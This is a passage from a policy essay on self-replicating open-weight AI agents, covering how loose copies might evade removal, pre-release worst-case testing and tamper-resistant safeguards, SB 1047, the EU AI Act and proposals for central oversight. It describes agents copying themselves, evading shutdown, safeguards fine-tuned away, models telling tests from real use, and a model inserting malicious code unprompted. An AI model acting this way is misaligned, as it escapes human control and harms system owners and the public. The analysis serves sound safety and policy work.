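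In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. They also cite the experiments at Fudan and Palisade as evidence that AI systems can already copy themselves. They concede that this ability did not evolve, but think it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. They describe Palisade's agents as exploiting weaknesses "autonomously". The agents did work out how to do this on their own, but the researchers had told them to break in and copy themselves.

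Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders judged animals by appearance for millennia without understanding genetics. He still supports the trio's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. They disagree mostly about how close the feral case is, and neither side has a way to measure that. Rana and Singh (2026) criticize this lack of a measure in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They want regulators to assess the whole system around a model, because a model's capabilities alone do not show whether agents built on it could evolve.

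It's also far from clear that selection among loose copies would favour more intelligent agents. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues expect people to select AI for greater cognitive capacity, which would close the gap that lets humans control it. On cheap devices, selection could favour less capable agents instead. Going by setup times alone, Anthropic's smaller model could go through two or three generations in the time the larger one takes to complete one. The token market favoured agents that were cheap and bad at arithmetic. An agent that floods a company with threats also gives people a reason to remove it, whereas one that quietly uses a little spare computing power may last for years. Selection might therefore produce simple, unobtrusive agents rather than powerful, aggressive ones, though a model too weak to break into new machines wouldn't spread far however fast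 it set itself up.

### Removing the easy copies first

Müller and colleagues compare trying to control evolving AI to using antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. A simple calculation shows how this could happen with agents. Suppose 1,000 copies are loose and would double every five days if left alone, and internet providers quarantine infected customers as fast as they did in the Mirai study. If the copies were all alike, they would slowly die out. But suppose ten of them copy themselves as fast as the others and have an inherited habit that halves the rate at which defenders remove them.

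| Day | Ordinary copies | Hard-to-remove copies | Total | Share that is hard to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 30 | 283 | 43 | 325 | 13% |
| 60 | 81 | 183 | 263 | 69% |
| 90 | 23 | 781 | 804 | 97% |
| 120 | 7 | 3,339 | 3,346 | 99.8% |

The total number of copies falls for seven weeks, giving the defenders good reason to think they are winning, and then starts to rise. By then, nearly half of the remaining copies are the kind that is hard to shut down.

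Partial removal changes which copies survive, but it also leaves far fewer of them, so this effect is not a reason to leave the agent alone. With no removal, the hard-to-remove copies would have stayed at 1 per cent of the population, but the population would have reached about 260 million after 90 days if the agent had found enough devices.

Removal prevents the takeover if it is fast enough to shrink even the variant that is hardest to remove. In the example, defenders would have to remove ordinary copies fast enough to halve their number every 2.5 days if copying stopped, instead of every 3.8. The hard copies, removed half as fast, would then hold steady, and any faster removal would eliminate both kinds. Defenders can therefore succeed without perfect control, so Müller and colleagues' claim that control will select for evasion "unless 100% efficient" is too strong as a guide to what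 defenders can achieve. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), another essay by Boudry, notes that smallpox is the only infectious disease that humans have eradicated, but they managed it without vaccinating everyone.

Speed also matters before any hard-to-remove variant exists, because each new copy is another chance for one to appear. Suppose that chance is one in 100,000. If defenders respond quickly enough that each copy leaves only 0.8 successors on average, 1,000 loose copies will produce about 4,000 more before they die out, and the probability that a hard-to-remove variant appears is about 4 per cent. If each copy leaves 0.99 successors, the population still dies out, but only after about 99,000 more copies, and the probability is about 60 per cent. Agents that deliberately rewrite their harness to avoid detection would produce such variants far more often, which makes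 a quick response even more important.

Natural selection acts on agents only if copies inherit what helped earlier copies survive. A copy may last for months because it happens to be in the home of someone who ignores letters from his internet provider, but its successors land in other homes and gain nothing from this. If the agent's notes record which types of device or which hosting companies left earlier copies alone, however, successors can try those first and so inherit an advantage that began as luck. Defenders can limit this effect with measures that don't depend on how an agent behaves. For instance, if a hosting company asks every customer for proof of identity, an agent gains little by keeping its traffic low, although one that is good at forging documents would gain a lot.

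Cadotte proves that two controls, each of which would wipe out a population by itself, can let it grow if defenders alternate between them. Suppose a crackdown on rented servers makes each copy of an agent there leave two successors on hijacked machines, while copies already on hijacked machines leave none. A crackdown on hijacked machines does the reverse. Sustaining either crackdown eliminates every copy within two generations. If defenders alternate, a population that starts on rented servers doubles each generation, because it always moves to the place they have just stopped targeting. The example is artificial, but it is a reason for hosting companies and internet providers to act at the same time.

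Even if every existing copy and its descendants are eventually eliminated, a permanent population can remain because people can keep launching new agents from the same downloaded weights. If ten new agents appear in each generation and each copy leaves 0.8 successors on average, the population settles at 10/(1 − 0.8), or 50. Each new launch is also another chance for a hard-to-remove variant to emerge. According to Cybernews, Anthropic's researchers want people to prepare for a world where replicators are "here to stay".

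Boudry thinks such a world would be tolerable. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome, and he points out that parasites rarely kill off their hosts. That record is reassuring about defenders' ability to adapt but less informative about attackers' ability to do so, because nearly all computer viruses have depended on people to write the next version.

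## Can the danger be dealt with before a model is released?

Anyone who has a model's weights can launch a new agent after defenders have removed the old ones. A developer can prevent that only before release. It can test what an attacker could do with the model, build in safeguards that are hard to remove, or keep the weights to itself, and a government can require any of these. So far, these measures work best against narrow dangers, such as help with biological weapons. They are much less effective against agents that nobody controls, because those agents depend on the same general skills that make a model useful.

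### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers often check an open-weight model by measuring how many dangerous requests it refuses. The result holds only until somebody trains the refusals away. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Stephen Casper points out that a quick search of Hugging Face finds some 7,000 models from which people have deliberately removed the safeguards. Someone with no technical skill can download one of those.

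Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this work, done on the larger of the two gpt-oss models, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had skilled engineers and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who lacked the means to train such a model from scratch.

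The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it rarely refused them. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training used a web browser and specialist material, including laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted mistakes. The cybersecurity training used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

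The biology training raised scores considerably, partly because the model had stopped refusing. But OpenAI's closed model o3 beat it on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and the two scored about the same on tests from an outside group, SecureBio. The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Neither model could get through any of five simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High". In biology, a model at that level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the altered gpt-oss was below High in both fields. OpenAI then published the unaltered version.

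This is a much better test than counting refusals, and Casper complains that developers have been slow to adopt such tests. But it tested for misuse. Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far below OpenAI's "High" level in that area. They also report no test of whether an agent could copy itself or pay for its own server, so a model that is good at both could still pass.

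The same gap appears in more recent guidance. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend worst-case tests before any release near the frontier, and lower danger thresholds than for closed models. They work for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. They leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Their description of the evidence is fair, but it is a poor reason to leave the risk out. They themselves stress that nobody can withdraw an open model, and such evidence would probably appear only after a release had gone wrong.

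### Why a pass can expire

A test measures what people can get a model to do with the methods available at the time. The methods keep improving after release, and people can apply them to the same weights.

In early 2025, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere published a model called s1. They took Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model released the previous September, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, which would cost less than $30 at the prices Palisade paid. On 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, fine-tuning raised the model's score from 8 to 15, and the score rose to 17 when the researchers made it generate longer reasoning.

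Nobody testing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B before its release in July 2024 could have trained it to copy a reasoning model's output, because OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model two months later. Such training would presumably improve Llama too, and Meta can't take back the weights it has released.

A better harness can have a similar effect without any training. The Toronto worm of June 2026, for example, ran on an unmodified model from 2025. The effect of harnesses is a reason to be careful with OpenAI's result, because most of the altered model's failures in cybersecurity came from managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, rather than from the hacking itself. Later harnesses may well fix such problems, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was simple. But gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reasoning training, so an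 attacker is unlikely to get as large an improvement as s1's for $30.

The developer of a closed model can test it again and withdraw it if it fails. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a model's training, tools or abilities as an agent change materially. Once a model's weights are public, the developer can only warn defenders if the model fails a new test. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to leave a safety margin for methods that don't exist yet, and has no good way to calculate how large it should be. A legal limit on the computing power used in training would avoid this difficulty, because that figure doesn't change after release. But computing power is a crude measure of danger, since small models keep catching up with older, larger ones.

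Comparing each new model only with its rivals can also miss a gradual increase in capability. Wallace and colleagues argued that gpt-oss added little to what other open-weight models could already do, but they also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach High.

### Safeguards that survive tampering

Most safeguards are easy to remove because developers add them at the end of training, when the model already has the dangerous knowledge. Filtering removes the dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

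The filter first searched for terms such as "pathogen". The stricter version discarded every document with at least two such terms, about 8 per cent of the total. In a milder version, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training. Models trained on the filtered data did much worse than an unfiltered model on questions about dangerous biology, scoring no better than chance in one format. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well.

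The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. After 10,000 steps, the models still had far less of that knowledge than the unfiltered one. (In each step, the training program adjusts the weights after a small batch of examples.) Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps.

This resistance is weaker than it sounds, because the whole attack took 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost perhaps $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 training steps could probably run thousands more. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training data, because the biology dataset in their study was part of a collection that cost over $200,000 to create.

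Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model was no worse at biology than a comparable one trained on all of it. Presumably the remaining half was still enough to teach the subject.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a finished model's safeguards harder to undo. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing when a dangerous topic comes up. Casper says the best of these methods withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or perhaps a couple of hundred. Tse and colleagues cite a study in which methods meant to erase knowledge failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

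Circuit breaking covers one weakness of filtering training data. When O'Brien and colleagues gave models a question along with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used the passage, while models with circuit breaking mostly didn't. But no combination of defences they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied such a passage.

More recently, researchers have tried to separate dangerous abilities from the rest of the model. In July 2026 Anthropic described a way to train selected abilities into modules that a developer could leave out of a release. Tse and colleagues note that the method has worked only at small scale.

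### Why autonomy is harder to remove

Filtering suits dangerous biology because the knowledge consists of precise facts from a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect filtering doesn't work for general tendencies. A model doesn't need any particular fact to be abusive, and other researchers who had filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones.

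The skills an agent needs to survive on its own are even harder to filter out of training data. After Palisade's agents had broken into a machine, the remaining steps were ones that engineers at AI companies take every day, and instructions for them are widely available online. The ability to plan a long task and recover from mistakes probably comes from training on code, mathematics and much else. Removing all of this material would leave a model that few people would want to use.

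Breaking into machines is a more specific skill to filter out, but defenders study the same weaknesses as attackers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. Attackers would also find hacking easier to train back into a model than biology, since OpenAI's 264 practice challenges came from public competitions. An agent with a browser can look up what it doesn't know, as the Toronto worm did when it read about new weaknesses, and an agent that rents its servers doesn't need to break into machines.

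Safety training is more useful against accidents. An owner who forgets about an agent hasn't tried to remove its safeguards, so a model trained to stop when its task is finished would probably still stop. However, the owner may have unintentionally weakened that training by fine-tuning the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while data filtering remained effective.

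Casper describes another option, the split release, in which the developer publishes some layers of the model and runs the others on its own servers. Every copy would depend on those servers, so the developer could still shut them all down. But people could no longer run the model offline or keep their data on their own computers. Casper says researchers still have to make such schemes secure, and an attacker might train replacements for the missing layers.

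### What SB 1047 required

If developers can't make an open model safe to release, a government could forbid the release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that this would miss the real weakness, because people can also remove the safeguards of closed models that companies offer for fine-tuning. Researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The objection is a good one about misuse, but it doesn't apply to shutdown, because OpenAI could still have switched off the altered model.

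California came close to passing a law on both problems in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener, applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It would have required their developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Some developers of open models feared that an early draft would make them responsible for copies they couldn't reach. The final text settled this by defining a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and every copy and derivative "controlled by a developer", so the duty didn't cover downloaded copies.

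The bill dealt with those copies through a different rule, which barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable "critical harm". This included mass casualties, or damage of at least $500 million, from criminal conduct by a model acting with little human oversight. Derivatives included copies that someone had combined with other software, which would cover most agents. So the developer of an open model had no duty to stop a loose agent, but it did have to consider before release what such an agent might do. Because a test can quickly go out of date, the rule would have left a lot of room for legal dispute.

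Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His objection was reasonable in the case of self-replication. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 27 billion parameters, like the one in Palisade's chain, would need about 600 trillion tokens to reach the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models. In 2025 California passed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't require an off switch.

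### What the EU can do about a downloaded model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers on paper. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself and ask the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

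All these requests go to the provider. If Mistral, a French company known for its open-weight models, released a dangerous one, the Commission could make it take the file off its website and stop selling access. Mistral could not delete copies that people had already downloaded, and the Act gives the Commission no way to do so. National authorities can act against a business that uses a dangerous AI system, and could order it to switch off an agent. But the Act's duties for users don't apply to someone running an agent for private purposes.

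Like SB 1047, the Act therefore relies mainly on measures taken before release. Open-weight models are exempt from some of its paperwork, but not if they pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of those models must test them against attack and report serious incidents. Özcan and colleagues note that the voluntary code of practice accompanying these rules encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, because monitoring afterwards is difficult.

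Someone who modifies a model can become its provider and take on the legal duties that come with that role. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training. A fine-tune like s1, which took seven GPU-hours, is far below that threshold.

### American and Chinese policy

The United States has favoured open release since 2025. In January of that year, President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on safety standards and reporting. In July, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable American rules specifically for open-weight models. The administration's AI Action Plan, from the same month, encouraged open models and let developers decide whether to release them.

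Export controls took Fable 5 offline, but they would be hard to use on open-weight models. American export rules generally exempt software and technology that anyone can obtain freely, so a letter like the one used for Fable 5 would have little legal basis once weights were public. The Commerce Department might try to require a licence before publication, but a court would probably have to decide whether it has that power. The AI Kill Switch Act would not affect downloaded copies.

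China regulates public AI services fairly closely, but mostly to address other concerns. According to Özcan and colleagues, its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models and focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. They include little about testing for unexpected behaviour. Tse and colleagues report that more recent guidance from the national cybersecurity standards committee, which deals directly with open models, calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users of the risks and specify forbidden uses. Someone who wants to launch an uncontrolled agent can ignore this advice.

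Chinese developers can still choose to be careful. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026 because the model could be misused. Selected security partners tested it first, then customers got access over a network, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders some time to prepare, but it didn't change what people could do with the weights once they were published, and Z.AI could have skipped the earlier stages.

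### Obstacles to a worldwide limit

A ban in one country does little if a company elsewhere publishes an equally capable model, because the file can cross any border. Suppose ten developers each have a dangerous model, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Shared tests would reduce that chance if they were good, but a flaw in them could mislead all ten at once.

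A fairly small number of governments would have to agree, since few companies can train a leading model and most of them are in the United States or China. But both governments see open models as a way to spread their own technology, so each would want proof that the other was keeping to the agreement.

Weights can also leak. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. In January 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer leaked a model that Mistral had shared for early access. Both leaks came from people who had received the weights legitimately. The controlled downloads that Tse and colleagues recommend as an alternative to full release carry the same risk. Letting outsiders test a model on the developer's servers is safer, though it limits what they can examine.

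Open models trail closed ones by between a few months and a year, so once a closed model shows signs of danger, governments have about that long to act before anyone can download something similar. SB 1047 took almost eight months to go from introduction to veto. The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. To act in time, governments would need to have already passed a law that takes effect when a model fails a particular test, and closed developers would have to report the failure promptly, even if it embarrassed them.

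Once the weights are public, the only legal limit left is a ban on having them. The weights of a 27-billion-parameter model take up about 54 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Decades of copyright enforcement have not stopped people from sharing pirated films, which are also easy to copy. To find most copies of the model, police would have to search private computers on a scale that few democracies would accept. A ban could still persuade law-abiding companies to delete the model and hosting companies to refuse it. That would prevent many accidents and make it harder to run the model on data-centre GPUs, but it would have little effect on someone who had the file at home and wanted to launch an agent that nobody could stop.

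## Does the missing off switch strengthen the case for central oversight?

If the law can't reach someone who already has the file at home, governments may want to act earlier by controlling who can build or release capable models. Central oversight means giving this control to one body or a few. The missing off switch is a good reason to check a model before its release, but a much weaker reason to control what people run afterwards. Finding a quiet agent on a home computer would require monitoring private computers, which some of the firmest supporters of oversight reject.

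### The argument in five premises

Advocates of oversight rarely set out the whole argument, but it seems to need five premises:

1. Open-weight models will be able to act alone at a dangerous level.
2. At least one copy will misbehave.
3. Nobody will be able to halt it.
4. Other defences will not contain the harm.
5. Central oversight would prevent this at an acceptable cost.

The second premise has the best support. During a test, Mythos 5 tried, unprompted, to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that evidence was starting to appear for concerns that had until recently been only theoretical. People also launch harmful agents on purpose. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to cause harm. It failed, but a more capable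 model with the same instructions might succeed.

The evidence only partly supports the first premise. Open-weight models have broken into machines and copied themselves, but the machines were easy targets. Closed models got into Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026, and open models trail closed ones by months, so stronger evidence about open models may come soon.

The third premise is true if it means that nobody can stop every copy of a released model. But the argument depends on the stronger claim that nobody can stop the copies that misbehave, and hosting companies, internet providers and owners can stop many of those.

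The fourth premise is mostly conjecture. It depends on whether agents copy themselves faster than defenders remove them, and on how much damage they do in the meantime. The Conficker worm, for example, survived for years without doing much damage. The fifth premise is conjecture too, since no government has tried central oversight of AI on the scale its advocates propose.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the off switch matters. Suppose the first premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the second 95 per cent if the first is true, and the fourth 10 per cent if the first three are. If an off switch works 70 per cent of the time, the third premise has a 30 per cent chance of being true, and the chance of uncontained harm is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.1, or about 2 per cent. Without a switch, the third premise might have a 90 per cent chance, which raises the chance of uncontained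 harm to about 7 per cent. If the fourth premise had a 50 per cent chance instead of 10, the chance of uncontained harm would be about 11 per cent with the switch and 34 per cent without it.

The lack of an off switch triples the risk whether defences are strong or weak, but the absolute increase is five times as large when they are weak. Someone who believes the defences are strong can therefore accept that nobody can switch off a loose agent and still see little need for central oversight.

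### A thousand operators

Suppose 1,000 operators run agents independently, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing control of one in a given year. The chance that at least one operator does so is:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

Over five years, the combined risk is more than 99 per cent, even though each operator's own risk is tiny. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes the same point without the arithmetic, warning that one person who releases a capable agent without safeguards is enough to cause a loss of control.

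The calculation does not account for how severe each loss is. Most would probably resemble the forgotten test agent on a rented server. If only one loss in 1,000 were catastrophic, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be about 0.1 per cent. That is still high for a catastrophe, and it adds up to almost 5 per cent over 50 years. Bostrom's definition of "easy nukes" includes this trade-off, since a more destructive incident can be harder to cause and still make the world vulnerable.

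The operators may not fail independently either. If they all run the same model, and each operator's 0.1 per cent risk comes entirely from a flaw that would affect every copy at once, the chance of any loss in a year falls from 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but a loss would involve all 1,000 operators together. The average is one loss a year in both cases. Defenders would much prefer the separate losses, because a team that can deal with one stray agent a year could not handle 1,000 in a day.

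Replacing the 1,000 operators with one central system similarly makes failures rarer, but each one can affect everybody who depends on the system. In OpenAI's July incident, about 700 agents under one company's control joined the same attack. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's commentary *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* argues that the incident counts against keeping AI in a "walled garden", since open weights played no part in it.

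The incident shows that a closed system can fail badly, but OpenAI could stop all its agents once it knew about them, so a central system's failures may be shorter. Whether the shorter duration makes up for their size depends on how fast the damage accumulates. An off switch is useful against a fraud that runs for months, but an attack on a power grid might be over before anyone used it.

### What could reach one graphics card?

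People who favour oversight have quite different measures in mind. The table compares four of them, using Qwen3.6-27B as the test case. This model copied itself across four countries in Palisade's demonstration, and it can run on one high-end consumer graphics card.

| Form of oversight | Before such a model is public | Once somebody runs it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Release licensing | Could block publication if tests reveal the danger | No effect |
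| Control of large computing clusters | Could prevent the training | Could prevent only very large retraining |
| An international body | Could apply either rule in every member country | No effect unless it also monitors private computers |
| Monitoring of private computers | Little effect on a developer's own release | Could find the agent, if the owner can't evade the monitoring |

Only the last measure could reach the agent on the graphics card. Unlike the other measures, an international body settles who is in charge but not what they control. It matters here mainly because a model published in one country is soon available in all of them.

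### Checks before a release

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its first Mythos model only to a small group of companies because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Bengio responded by calling for an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee the development and deployment of advanced AI. He wants an international arrangement that includes China, and he warned that open-weight models could become more dangerous than Mythos.

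Bengio worries about closed models as well as open ones. He objected that Anthropic alone had decided who could use Mythos to protect their systems, which left out many companies and countries. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists three kinds of catastrophic risk: chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control. A regulator that prevented chaos by leaving capable AI to two or three companies would make the concentration of power worse.

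If a drug turns out to be harmful, doctors can stop prescribing it and pharmacies can return their stock. A regulator of open-weight models could not withdraw a harmful model after its release, so it should demand a larger safety margin than it would for a closed model with the same test results. The need for this larger margin is probably the clearest way the missing off switch strengthens the case for oversight.

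The regulator would depend on tests that are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. They don't recommend any policy, but they describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench useless rules and waiting may leave people unprotected. Open weights make waiting riskier, because a government that changes its mind can't withdraw the models released in the meantime.

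A regulator would have options besides approving or refusing a release. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio says openness is not "a black and white thing" and comes in many levels of access. For example, a regulator could permit access over a network for a year before deciding whether to allow the release of the weights.

Anthropic also wants checks before release, though its position is easy to misread. In July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered action against open models, and that dozens of technology companies signed a letter urging it not to restrict them. OpenAI signed the letter and Anthropic didn't, although Axios' *OpenAI and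 Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had grouped the two companies together days earlier.

In a statement on 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anyone who wants to launch an uncontrolled agent is also unlikely to be one.

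Amodei instead asks for three measures: tighter controls on chips for China, action against companies that train on the outputs of American models on an industrial scale, and mandatory testing. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He says testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible because biological weapons threaten China too.

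He doesn't explain what should happen to a model that fails. The test would achieve little if the developer could release the model anyway. Blocking its release would ban that particular model, which is consistent with opposing a ban on open models in general. The same test could still affect open and closed developers differently. A closed developer whose model fails can add a filter to its servers and monitor what customers do, whereas anyone who downloads an open model can remove the filter.

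This gives Anthropic a commercial interest in strict tests. Axios notes that companies with closed models stand to gain from scrutiny of open ones, and that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture. Anthropic's interest is a good reason for someone else to design the tests, but it isn't evidence of whether a particular model is dangerous.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang, proposes a narrower rule under which governments would agree never to allow the release of weights for a model with the skill of an expert virologist. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think publishing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists could then use it too.

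For other safeguards, they prefer liability to licensing because, they argue, best practice changes every year and most government agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would have the law presume developers partly responsible when someone uses their AI to cause serious harm, which would encourage care before a release. But a court can award damages only after the harm. A small developer that could never pay for a catastrophe also has little reason to care whether the damages would be $1 billion or $100 billion.

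The virology rule also leaves out much of what worries the people who wrote it. They describe an unleashed agent that copies itself between data centres and steals money to pay for larger projects. A model could be good at both while knowing very little about viruses.

### Limits on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction, would intervene earlier, when models are trained. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could veto decisions by the coalition's technical body. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require on-site American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs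 between 10²² and 10²⁴.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so an unmonitored cluster of that size would need about two years to exceed the 10²⁴ limit.

These limits are low enough to affect models that people can run at home. The treaty would have prohibited training a 27-billion-parameter model on as many tokens as Alibaba used for its Qwen3 models, because that takes about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

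The treaty would do much less about models that are already public. Scher and colleagues concede that it isn't feasible to stop people from using released weights. They would cap further training of those models at 10²³ operations to prevent large modifications. But small modifications can matter a great deal. The s1 fine-tune, for example, took at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/4,000 of the limit, and ran on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the treaty would leave unmonitored. Someone could train away a model's refusals without breaking the treaty or facing an inspection.

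This is a gap only if one expects the treaty to deal with loose agents. Its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues explain that it has to take effect before anyone trains a dangerous system. If a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control running models as well as training them, which would be far more invasive. The missing off switch supports that reasoning because it makes a late start much worse.

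Early limits would also weaken over time. The number of operations needed to reach a given capability level has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a level that takes 16 H100s to reach today would take one H100 in two and a half years. The treaty would therefore restrict research into better training methods, which Scher and colleagues say is normally a bad idea. They expect that without this restriction, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and consider it morally undesirable to try.

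MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. *Superintelligence Strategy* is sceptical of voluntary moratoria because armies want the capabilities that would trigger a halt, and because nobody could verify compliance. The inspectors MIRI proposes would address the verification problem, but not the military demand for those capabilities.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also reject the opposite plan, a single American project to build superintelligence first, because China might sabotage or attack it. They would rely on deterrence, in which each state knows that its rivals will disable any AI project that threatens them. Deterrence depends on a government having something to lose, such as a data centre. It does little against a loose agent, because a copy on a stranger's graphics card has no government behind it to threaten.

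### Watching private computers

Bostrom is the best-known source for the idea of monitoring widely enough to find a copy of an open-weight agent. He points out that, for some dangerous inventions, the surveillance would have to be in place beforehand. For AI, this would mean monitoring home computers before anyone knew whether open-weight agents could do serious harm.

He also describes narrower measures against particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored providers could offer DNA synthesis as a service, so that people wouldn't need to own the machines. Closed AI models already work much like this. His paper therefore supports keeping the most dangerous models on their developers' servers at least as much as it supports monitoring everyone's computer.

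The case for surveillance is stronger the more likely the vulnerable-world hypothesis is. Bostrom describes the relationship as "roughly proportional", according to a commenter who quotes him on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of him. Since no loose agent has yet come close to devastating anything, the case for monitoring every computer because of such agents is weak for now.

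Such monitoring would create a new danger. In the example of the 1,000 operators, the yearly chance of a catastrophe was 0.1 per cent. Suppose a surveillance agency could eliminate that risk, but had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of being taken over by a despot, who would be hard to remove. If his rule were as bad as the catastrophe, the agency would bring no net benefit.

Scher and colleagues answer a similar objection to their treaty. They admit that governments could abuse its inspections and its tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. That argument is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it, but it doesn't justify inspecting home computers to catch an agent that sends spam.

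### Is loss of control mainly a laboratory problem?

Some AI safety researchers worry less about open models because they think loss of control is mainly a problem inside the leading laboratories. The most capable models appear there first, so dangerous behaviour should too, which would give developers time to warn everyone else. The laboratories could also use their stronger models to find and repair weaknesses before a weaker open model could exploit them.

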